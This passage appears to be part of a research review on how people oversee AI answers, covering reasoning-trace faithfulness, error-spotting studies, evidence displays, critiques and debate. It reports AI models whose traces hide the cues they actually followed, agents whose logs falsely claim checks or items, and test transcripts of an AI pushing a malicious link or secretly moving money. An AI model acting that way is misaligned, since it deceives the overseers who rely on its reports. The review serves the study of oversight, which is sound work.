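In the main study, 43 people used either an explanation they could only read, one they could edit by hand, or CoExplain. Both kinds of editing improved people's understanding of the model and brought the model closer to their own views. Aiming for that closeness is risky, since the students' views had been less accurate than the guideline. CoExplain's suggestions partly addressed this risk by keeping the model's performance near the best achievable while preserving much of what the user had written.

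People can edit the text of a language model's reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a system that turns the reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1 into a branching diagram. People can add, change or delete steps, and the system pauses for their input on assumptions that depend on their circumstances. The model then writes its answer from the edited reasoning.

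Sixteen people compared Hippo with a version that showed the same kind of reasoning as ordinary editable text. On seven-point scales, they reported more control with Hippo (5.8 against 4.2), more awareness of the model's assumptions (6.3 against 4.7) and more confidence in their decisions (6.1 against 5.1). They considered personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents in cognitive decline. These have no agreed right answer, so the study couldn't measure whether the decisions improved.

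Participants rarely changed a step without a question from Hippo. One left the reasoning alone because it "made a lot of sense", but reasoning that contains a mistake could also make sense to a reader. After working on the reasoning, seven people felt more cautious about the final answer and seven felt less cautious. One of the less cautious participants trusted the answer because it would reflect their feedback, but such an answer will tend to agree with them whether or not they are right.

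## Reading the AI's reasoning steps

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads the whole loan file and writes its reasoning before giving a verdict. The officer now sees several paragraphs about the woman's nine years in one job, her debts and her covering letter, followed by a recommendation to decline. Those paragraphs are a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text or list of steps that an AI presents as the way it reached its answer.

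The officer can read a trace without knowing statistics, but a trace has no fixed list of cues. A weight of 0.8 on low debt applies to every applicant, so the officer can compare it with a better weight. A sentence such as "her debts are a concern" gives no weight, and the next applicant's trace may not mention debts at all. The officer can judge whether the argument in this file is sound, but can't easily tell whether the model treats similar applicants alike.

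Traces can also be very long. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen models solving maths problems wrote dozens of steps per problem, sometimes over 100, and one of them wrote hundreds or even more than 1,000 in its "thinking" mode. People who looked for errors in such traces for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) complained that they were repetitive and badly organised, and lost track of the reasoning when the model corrected itself. Some checked the plan, some checked the key assumptions, and one looked for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Two officers could likewise check different parts of the same trace.

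The most serious difference is that a regression's weights produce its score, whereas a reasoning trace is more text from the same model, and the answer may not depend on the reasons in it.

### Faithful traces and valid traces

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. A faithful trace can still contain mistakes, so the guide treats validity (whether the reasoning is correct) as a separate question.

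Suppose the model misreads the woman's debt payments as 65% of her income, declines the loan for that reason and says so in the trace. The trace is faithful but wrong, and an officer who compares it with the file will find the mistake. Now suppose an earlier reviewer left a note in the file recommending rejection, and the model follows the note but discusses only the woman's debts in its trace. Everything in that trace may be true and the argument may be reasonable, so the officer could check every line without discovering that the model had followed the note.

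Careful reading can reveal an invalid step, but testing faithfulness usually takes experiments on the model. A correct answer doesn't establish that the reasoning is either valid or faithful. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a trace can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid derivation of it.

### Tests of faithfulness

In the best-known test of reasoning traces, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and check whether the model switches to B and whether its trace mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study which found that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time.

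Du and colleagues measured how much each step of a trace affected the answer. They cut a trace off at a given step, had the model finish it 50 times, and recorded the share of completions that reached its original answer. A step's importance is how much that share changes when the step is included. One geometry solution contained two remarks that look equally important on the page. The first, that the model might have made an error in the problem setup, did not change the share. The second, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

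Steps that clearly changed the share by more than 10 percentage points were rare, at 1.8% of steps for the smallest model with thinking mode off. Other language models were poor at identifying these steps from the text. The best scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise.

Models trained to identify important steps did better, but mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5%, 55% to 60% were important in those traces, compared with 8% to 16% in traces with a correct answer. This may be of limited help in catching errors because, as Du and colleagues note, the important step in a wrong solution is often just the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

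They also repeated the hint test on 100 personal stories whose writers had behaved badly, according to a strong community consensus. The hint suggested that the writer was not in the wrong. The model sided with the writer 37% of the time without the hint and 95% of the time with it. The share of traces with at least one important step fell from 58% to 15%. With the hint, the model's answer was usually settled before it wrote any reasoning.

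A necessary step, such as a calculation, can get a low score if the model would write it every time, because including it then changes nothing. The hint result is harder to explain this way, because the hint changed many of the answers and the reasoning after it rarely changed them.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports related evidence that nine open-weight models often settled on an answer internally before stating it, then kept writing as if they were still working it out. These models, like those Du and colleagues tested, are much smaller than the leading ones, so the exact figures may not apply to the systems a bank would use.

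People also have trouble telling which steps in a trace depend on which. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from traces and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They then asked 80 people with university degrees which of four earlier sentences the later one had depended on. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

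One trace concerned a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without it, the model began planning what to find first instead. Removing the earlier sentence that gave the distance, which a reader would naturally choose as the important one, made no difference, presumably because the distance was also in the question.

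That change is in what the model wrote next, and the model solved every problem correctly. The experiment therefore shows that people misunderstand how a model uses its own text, but not that they would overlook a mistake in it. An unfaithful trace can still help an overseer if the mistake is visible in it.

### Planted errors in six formats

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the layout of a reasoning trace affects how well people find mistakes. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research in six formats, and kept 27 problems that it solved correctly in all six. For nine of these, they planted a single error in some of the traces, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

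The participants were 50 students from one university. Each checked one problem for errors in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. They could name the faulty step, say there was no error, or say they couldn't tell, which counted as flagging the trace. At the end, they chose the format they had found most helpful overall.

| Format | Flawed traces flagged | Sound traces flagged | Faulty step located | Chosen as most helpful |
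|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 | 3 people |
| Plain step-by-step | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 | 11 |
| Majority of five attempts | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 | 0 |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 | 13 |
| Series of subproblems | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 | 11 |
| Template applied to the problem | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 7 |

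Nearly half the students preferred either the plan or the subproblems, but the plain steps had the lowest false-alarm rate, at 8%, compared with 19% for the plan and 21% for the subproblems. Students also located the faulty step most often with the plain steps. Yet more students chose the subproblems than any other format as the best for evaluating a solution critically.

The plain steps did not help students notice that something was wrong. The catch rate with plain steps was 92%, the lowest of the six formats, though the others were only slightly higher. Adjusted for the small counts, sensitivity (d') was between 2.1 and 2.7 for every format, and the direct answer did as well as the plain steps. The differences in false alarms amount to about three traces and could easily be due to chance.

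The advantage in locating errors is more convincing, at least over the plan and the template. It is useful because an officer who knows which step is wrong can correct it instead of starting again. But the subproblems worked almost as well, so the result doesn't show that structure in general makes errors harder to locate.

These conditions were also unusually favourable. The traces averaged fewer than four steps, and the students knew they were looking for errors. They saw the same problem six times, so anyone who had already read a correct version could spot a faulty one by comparison. A loan officer gets one trace and usually has no correct version to compare it with.

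### Missing steps and confident wording

For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people online and showed each of them a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a single trace of an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The AI's verdict matched the label in a public dataset half the time.

The researchers left some of the reasoning intact. In the rest, they removed a necessary step, introduced a contradiction, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the description. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error and rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

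| Reasoning | Flagged as containing an error | Flagged, verdict right | Flagged, verdict wrong | Agreement, verdict right | Agreement, verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 16% | 4% | 27% | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Missing step | 39% | 31% | 48% | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 55% | 82% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 51% | 78% | 4.7 | 2.1 |

People missed about 60% of the omissions but only about a third of the other errors. Contradictions and invented details appear in the text, but a reader can notice a missing step only by knowing what should have been there. Readers may also fill the gap themselves without realising it. If the bank's AI leaves out whether the woman's debts are about to end, an officer who assumes it checked will see nothing wrong.

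Omissions were also the most common error when Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six AI models produced without any planted errors. AI checkers had similar trouble finding them. When told to look for errors in general, they found 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of the intact reasoning. When given a list of error types, they found 79% with the same false-alarm rate. When told to look only for omissions, they found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the intact reasoning. A list of error types might help human overseers too, but Park and colleagues didn't test this on people.

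People flagged errors more often when the verdict was wrong, even when the reasoning was intact. Flags on intact reasoning that led to a wrong verdict may not be false alarms, because such reasoning probably has something wrong with it. Still, the pattern suggests that many people decided whether they liked the verdict before looking for faults.

The agreement ratings show that finding faults in the reasoning is different from catching wrong verdicts. People mostly disagreed with wrong verdicts even when the reasoning was intact, but a contradiction in the reasoning lowered their average agreement with right verdicts from 5.9 to 4.6. The planted errors therefore reduced agreement more when the AI was right than when it was wrong. This may be specific to moral questions, where people can reach a verdict without help.

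Park and colleagues also varied the tone by adding phrases such as "might" or "without doubt". People flagged errors in 50% of cases when the wording was hedged, 47% when it was neutral and 41% when it was confident. Agreement and trust barely changed. The flagging rates appear to combine intact and faulty reasoning, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections. The drop was largest for omissions, which suggests that the confident tone did lead people to miss some real errors.

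### A sensible plan, badly carried out

An AI's own mistakes may be harder to find than errors planted by researchers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied an AI agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and logs its plan, actions and screenshots. They ran three studies using the agent's own errors, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

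In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Participants found the logs long and repetitive, and many checked only the final answer unless something in it looked odd.

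The second study compared three designs for summarizing the log. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in order. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, along with assumptions the agent had made. With each design, participants judged three finished tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer.

Participants correctly identified 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the written summary and 65% with the specification. For right answers, the figures were 92%, 83% and 100%. Each design came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap. Participants also spent longest on wrong answers with the specification, and opened the full log more often than with the other designs. This extra checking may have helped as much as the list of requirements.

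Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Another was satisfied that the agent had visited the right website and looked in the staff directory. These descriptions may well have been accurate, since the steps were sensible and the agent had made its mistake while carrying one out.

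The same thing could easily happen at the bank. Suppose an agent plans to find the applicant's credit record, add up her debts and compare the total with her income, but then opens the record of someone with the same name. The plan is still right, and an officer who would have followed the same plan recognises it and takes that as a sign that the answer is right.

A reasonable-looking plan is only weak evidence that the agent's answer is right. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent is right on 80% of applications, and that its plan looks reasonable 90% of the time when it is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. Seeing a reasonable plan should then raise the officer's confidence only from 80% to 82%. A strange plan is more informative and should lower it to 67%. Some participants did find errors this way. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review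 had children, although the task required it.

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the log, so clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the new interface. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows of the table follow from the published averages.

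| | Ordinary log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to catch an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g). Participants caught errors faster with the new interface (g = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (g = 0.18). The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms, as participants caught 54% of errors with both interfaces. When they accepted a wrong answer, they were considerably more confident with the new interface (g = 0.85). With so few participants, all of these estimates are rough, and the uncertainty ranges for speed and accuracy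 include zero.

The change in confidence could matter even though the catch rate stayed the same. With the ordinary log, people were less confident when they accepted wrong answers than when they accepted right ones, so a bank could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second officer. With the new interface that difference disappeared, so the bank could not have used confidence to choose which approvals to recheck.

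The green ticks beside the requirements may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the interface by hand and based the ticks on the agent's own log, so if the agent had wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant still saw a tick. One participant accepted an answer because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, but as with the flowchart, a list can make sense even if the agent hasn't done what is on it.

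### Steps written for the reader

Another approach is to have the AI write its reasoning so that people can check it one step at a time. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 to divide its solutions to school maths problems into self-contained steps, each with a goal, the facts it relied on and a partial result. Readers could click on a step to highlight the earlier ones it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could describe it, and the model would redo the solution from that point.

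In the experiment, 37 people used this version and 43 read ordinary step-by-step solutions. Everyone checked four answers, two of which the model had got wrong on its own. People rated the structured version as easier to use (6.1 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale) and more useful (5.8 against 5.4). But those who used it judged 62% of the answers correctly, compared with 68% for those who read the ordinary solutions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

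The accuracy figures combine right and wrong answers, but the study's sample sizes give some indication of how often people caught the errors. Only 13 of the 37 people with the structured version recognised at least one of the two wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary solutions. People with the structured version therefore caught at most 35% of the wrong answers. The gap between the groups is suggestive but could be due to chance. Among those who found a mistake, feedback led to a correct solution 36% of the time with the structured version and 60% with the ordinary one, which is also not a significant difference.

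Schröppel suggests that the length of the structured solutions may have cancelled out their benefits. They were about three times as long as ordinary solutions because each step had to repeat information that an ordinary solution leaves implicit. This repetition lets the reader check a step in isolation but also adds to what they have to check. The result also fits the 1992 baseball experiment, in which students found feedback equally helpful whether or not it improved their predictions.

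### AI overseers and longer traces

Long traces had a different effect when the overseers were language models. In the signal detection study *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen and colleagues had five models check restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements, such as a low price and good service. In half the cases, they planted an error by recommending a restaurant that broke one requirement. The overseer could always see a customer review that revealed the problem.

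The recommendation came with one of four traces. The first was blank, the second was a four-step summary, and the third went through the requirements one by one. The fourth also included a claim that the AI had double-checked a particular requirement, and this claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong. The study produced 4,551 usable judgments on 19 restaurant tasks.

The overseers caught 99.3% of the errors when they saw no trace and all of them when they saw the longest one, but their false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Sensitivity stayed roughly the same while the rejection threshold fell, so the overseers had only become more likely to reject. The false-alarm rate rose most for Qwen3-Next-80B, from 58% to 96%, and much less for two of Anthropic's Claude models, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

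Part of the problem was that the reviews did not name the restaurants they described. In about 60% of false alarms, the overseer complained that it couldn't match a review to a restaurant. Adding the names removed this complaint and made false alarms less common, but the false alarm rate still rose with longer traces in the three models that weren't from Anthropic, including from 25% to 65% in Qwen3-Next-80B. These overseers seem to have treated each additional claim in the trace as needing proof, and some rejected good recommendations because no review confirmed every claim.

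People may not react as the models did. The models had only a handful of short reviews and were told to verify every claim because the assistant was sometimes wrong. A person with a long log may check a few claims and trust the rest. In the browser studies, some participants didn't open all the screenshots behind a claim, and several accepted an answer just because it came with supporting evidence. A longer trace could make such readers reject less often.

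The results also don't show what happens when the evidence of an error is hidden. The overseers caught almost every error even without seeing a trace, so a trace could hardly help them catch more. Their success with the longest trace shows only that a false claim didn't make them ignore a review in front of them. If the review had been missing, they would have had to decide whether to look for it, and a claim that someone had already checked could have persuaded them not to. Chen and colleagues didn't test human overseers or hidden errors.

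In the first browser study, this happened to a participant who asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The participant believed the log, which recorded three items in the basket, although the browser on the same screen showed only two.

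## Evidence, critiques and debate in place of a verdict

The participant with the pizza order could have caught the agent's mistake by looking at the basket. This suggests showing the overseer the evidence needed for a check, without the AI's conclusion. The bank officer might see the page of the credit record that lists the woman's debts, without a recommendation. Or the officer might see the recommendation next to a second AI's objection, such as that one of those debts ends next month.

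### Fact-checking with nine kinds of help

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared what happens when people see different parts of an AI's work. The study used 1,918 sentences from answers the Gemini chatbot had given users. Trained raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate.

The AI was a version of Gemini that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied relevant quotes, explained whether they supported each claim and then labelled the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common label as its answer and the share of usable runs that gave that label as its confidence.

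The AI labelled 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online, who could search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those 280 to people and the rest to the AI gave 89.3% accuracy, more than either achieved alone.

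The researchers then recruited ten groups of about 72 people to check the sentences the AI was unsure about. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output, ranging from search results alone to everything the AI had produced, including its reasoning, label and confidence. "Evidence" in the table means the quotes the AI had picked out, which always appeared with the search results.

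There are only two labels, so anyone who labels a sentence correctly when the AI is wrong has in effect rejected the AI's answer, even if the screen didn't show it. The catch rate is therefore people's accuracy when the AI was wrong. Figures marked ≈ and all values of d' and c are rough estimates from the published averages and regressions.

| Shown to the rater | Correct overall | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d') | Rejection threshold (c) |
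|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 62% | 29% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Search results | 68.7% | ≈64% | ≈29% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Evidence | 73.3% | 64% | 21% | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Label and confidence | ≈68% | ≈53% | ≈22% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Evidence, reasoning and label | 69.8% | ≈45% | 14% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Evidence, reasoning, label and confidence | ≈69% | ≈46% | 16% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | ≈59% | ≈31% | 0.7 | 0.1 |

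Evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and label produced the fewest false alarms but the lowest catch rates. People who saw all three became much more willing to accept the AI's answer but hardly better at telling when it was wrong.

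The forms missing from the table, including the label alone and reasoning without a label, also helped when the AI was right. They seemed to lower the catch rate too, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Even with evidence, the catch rate rose by only 2.5 points, which could easily be due to chance, so the benefit came almost entirely from fewer false alarms. That is still a better result than most explanations have produced, because people didn't let more errors through in exchange.

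Quotes can help even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, because an AI can find the right web page and misread it. A person who sees only the quote may read it correctly. If they also see the AI's misreading, they have to notice that it is wrong.

### Practice, and errors made with confidence

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence, to test how much it could add to the combined system. The raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. With the AI deciding the other sentences, combined accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help.

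Some of that gain probably came from practice, because the raters who saw evidence could have taken part in the earlier experiments, while the 89.3% came from the first round. In a later round, practised individual raters without help were right on 74.1% of the unsure sentences, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer gave a significant advantage, as the combined system scored 90.5% with it and 90.3% without it. Individual raters who saw the full output of reasoning, label and confidence now did worse than those without help, at 70.0%.

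Experienced raters had presumably learned to find good sources themselves, so the AI's search saved them less work. A bank that tested a display on new officers might therefore keep using it long after it stopped helping them.

Better displays also can't help people catch errors in sentences the combined system never shows them. The AI made about 236 errors, and around 125 of these were on sentences where its confidence was above 62%, which nobody saw. These 125 make up about three-quarters of the errors that remained when the combined system scored 91.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the system might do slightly worse on new ones.

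### Showing the AI's two best answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested the same approach outside fact-checking, on a mixture of puzzles, science questions, fact searches, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be behaving suspiciously. On the 952 questions used for the main comparison, the AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority vote of online participants was right 49.9% of the time.

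Sending the AI's least confident answers to people raised combined accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%. In practice the routing was poor because the AI was often as confident when wrong as when right. On the transcripts of suspicious behaviour, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A bank that used confidence to choose which files an officer reviews would get no help finding such errors.

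Xu and colleagues then tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their overall accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. Accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions where the AI's main answer was right. The rise from 19.3% to 24.6% on questions where it was wrong was not statistically significant.

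When the AI offered two answers, people tended to fix on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right. When the AI's main answer was wrong, 61% of responses still followed one of its suggestions. Only 22% of those responses were correct, compared with 29% of responses that rejected both suggestions.

### Splitting a question into smaller ones

The other kind of help split each question into about nine smaller ones. GPT-5-mini answered them all, asked people to answer those it was unsure about, and combined the answers into a final one. On average, this didn't significantly change accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong, but there were large differences between tasks. The table gives results by majority vote.

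| Type of question | People alone | With smaller questions | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact searches | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Long stories | 6 of 16 | 10 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| Graduate-level science | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Suspicious AI behaviour | 9 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 14 of 17 |

The numbers are small, but the last row is hard to attribute to chance. In two of the transcripts, none of the smaller questions addressed whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening, and GPT-5-mini divided the transcript into ten questions about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In the other, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the questions were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks.

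The AI chose the questions, so people could correct only what those questions covered. A loan officer could face the same problem if given a list of checks that covers the woman's income and debts but not whether the covering letter is genuine.

This method suits fact searches better because someone can look up the answer to each part separately. The gain on long stories is less informative about people because they answered almost none of the smaller questions there. Xu and colleagues suggest that the method avoided overreliance because people didn't see the AI's answers, but they also describe a screen that displayed the AI's answer to every smaller question. The lack of an effect may instead mean that people had little influence on the final answer.

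### What a check costs and what it reveals

People don't check everything, and often they have good reason not to. Jain and colleagues describe overreliance as often a rational trade-off between costs and benefits, citing work that includes a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues. In a simple version of that trade-off, checking an answer is worthwhile if:

chance the AI is wrong × chance the check reveals it × value of catching the error > cost of the check

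Suppose the officer thinks the model is wrong on one application in ten, and that catching an error is worth an hour of work. Reading the whole file takes 20 minutes and reveals 80% of errors. The expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes, which is less than the 20 minutes of reading, so the officer approves the recommendation without reading the file. If the screen highlights the relevant line of the credit record, the same check might take only two minutes, which would make it worthwhile.

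Now suppose the screen shows a fluent explanation that also takes two minutes to read but would sound equally good for most wrong answers. If reading it reveals only 20% of errors, the benefit is 1.2 minutes, which is less than the reading time, so the officer should skip it. A check therefore has to be quick and give a clear result.

Checking also becomes less valuable as the AI improves. If the model is wrong on only one application in fifty, checking even the highlighted line is not worth a minute of the officer's time. The officer may also consider only their own time and reputation, while the bank or the applicant bears most of the harm from an error. The officer will then check less often than the bank would want.

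Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they read individual questions. The AI's suggestions helped when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long story. They did harm on tedious problems such as nested logical expressions, which a careful person could solve, because a ready-made answer let people skip the work.

Paying for accuracy changes the trade-off, but it didn't fix overreliance in the fact-checking study. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their labels right. Among raters working without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on sentences the AI had got wrong from 61% to 67%. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and label still got only about 40% of these sentences right, by an estimate from the regression. They may have been willing to check the AI's reasoning but found it convincing.

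### Citations in a debt court

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Fok and Weld among the evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance if they let people verify a recommendation against relevant evidence. Explanations that only hint at how the AI reasoned don't let people do this.

Worledge and colleagues applied the idea to debt cases in Los Angeles where the defendant hasn't responded. Court staff must confirm more than a dozen legal requirements in about 55 pages of documents before the court rules for the company that bought the debt, and they spend about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had granted and found that 4% should have failed outright and another 10% should have led to a smaller award.

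Their system recommends whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the quotes or tables in the original documents that it relied on. In an experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. The largest gains came on requirements that take a lot of searching, where the system cut errors by up to 62%.

This supports the idea that saving people a search is useful. The students also saw the system's verdict, though, so the average gain doesn't show whether they caught more of its errors. Highlighted quotes make it easy to check what the AI found, but people still have to read the file to check that it missed nothing.

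### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach is to change when people see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing, meaning any step that interrupts a quick judgment and pushes people to think. Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose.

In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals. They had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and explained its suggested replacements. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, while others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

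| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Person picked the AI's ingredient | | 64% | 48% |
| Person picked another wrong ingredient | | 27% | 26% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but people in the forcing groups still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three versions of forcing didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than having to wait.

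Forcing made no difference to accuracy across all the meals, with people picking the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Those averages imply that when the AI was right, their accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%, so their false-alarm rate rose from about 28% to 33%. They also caught more of the AI's errors, 52% compared with 36%. Together, these changes correspond to a rise in d' from roughly 0.2 to 0.5 and a lower threshold for rejecting the AI's answer. Forcing seems to have made people somewhat better at spotting the AI's errors and also more suspicious of it.

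People rated the forcing designs as more complex. The more people trusted and liked a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing than people who don't when the task was to get both the ingredient and its replacement right, but the two groups gained about equally on the ingredient alone.

Judging first leaves a record of what the officer thought before seeing the model's answer, a practical advantage that the experiment didn't measure. The bank can use that record to estimate the officer's own cue weights and to find out how often officers abandon a correct judgment because of the model.

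### Arguments for several answers

An AI can also set out the arguments on several sides without picking one. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people reporting illegal posts on social media. Under European law, such reports should give reasons, so users have to work out which law a post might break.

The 450 participants looked through a simulated feed based on German criminal law. One group saw the AI's choice of law with a short rationale. Another saw arguments for and against each possible law, with none selected, and a third had no AI. Participants with an AI reported two posts, one on which the AI was right and one on which the researchers had planted an error.

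When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against chose the right law more often than people who saw a single recommendation, and their mistakes were closer to the right answer. When the AI was right, the single recommendation made people faster. But it didn't improve the reasons people gave in their reports, and sometimes made them worse than the reasons people gave without AI.

This fits the fact-checking results, in which people handled the AI's errors worst when they saw its label along with its reasoning. But someone who rejects one bad argument in a set still has the AI's arguments about the other laws, whereas someone who rejects a wrong recommendation can choose another law but has no arguments from the AI about the alternatives.

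### Critiques

A critique points out a possible flaw in an answer. If the bank's model recommends declining the woman's loan, a critic might object that the model counted a debt she has already repaid. The officer can then check that specific claim with little effort.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites two studies in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws, one in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and one in code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). It also warns that AI critics can invent problems. According to Jain and colleagues, the critic in the 2024 study outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone.

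Invented problems matter because most of the model's recommendations are right. Suppose a critic objects to 16 of the model's 20 wrong recommendations and also to 16 of its 80 right ones. If an officer rejects every recommendation that draws an objection, half of the rejections will be wrong, and the officer's d' will be about 1.7. An officer who can tell real objections from invented ones 90% of the time will catch about 14 errors and wrongly reject only one or two right recommendations, for a d' of 2.6. The officer's ability to check the critic's objections therefore makes a large difference.

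People may find it easier to judge a critique than the original answer. In recursive self-critiquing, people also critique the critiques.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that accuracy on maths questions from China's university entrance exam was 66% for answering, 83% for critiquing answers and 91% for critiquing those critiques. Part of the gain comes from the extra work that each level builds on. With about the same total effort, a majority vote among several answers scored 82%, and a vote among several critiques scored 87%.

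A critique can also make overseers' judgments more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people read the same AI critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with one paper and four readers is weak evidence, but a bank that wants independent opinions from several officers probably shouldn't start by giving them all the same critique.

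### What a debate adds

In a debate, two AIs defend opposite answers and reply to each other, and a person decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to oversee AI systems that know more than their overseers. They reasoned that it should be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. The opposing debater would have a reason to point out the flaw in a wrong answer, so the overseer wouldn't have to find it.

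Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, who takes questions and defends an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. The table shows how often people chose the right answer in three studies that made this comparison.

| Study | What the debaters had | After a debate | After a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
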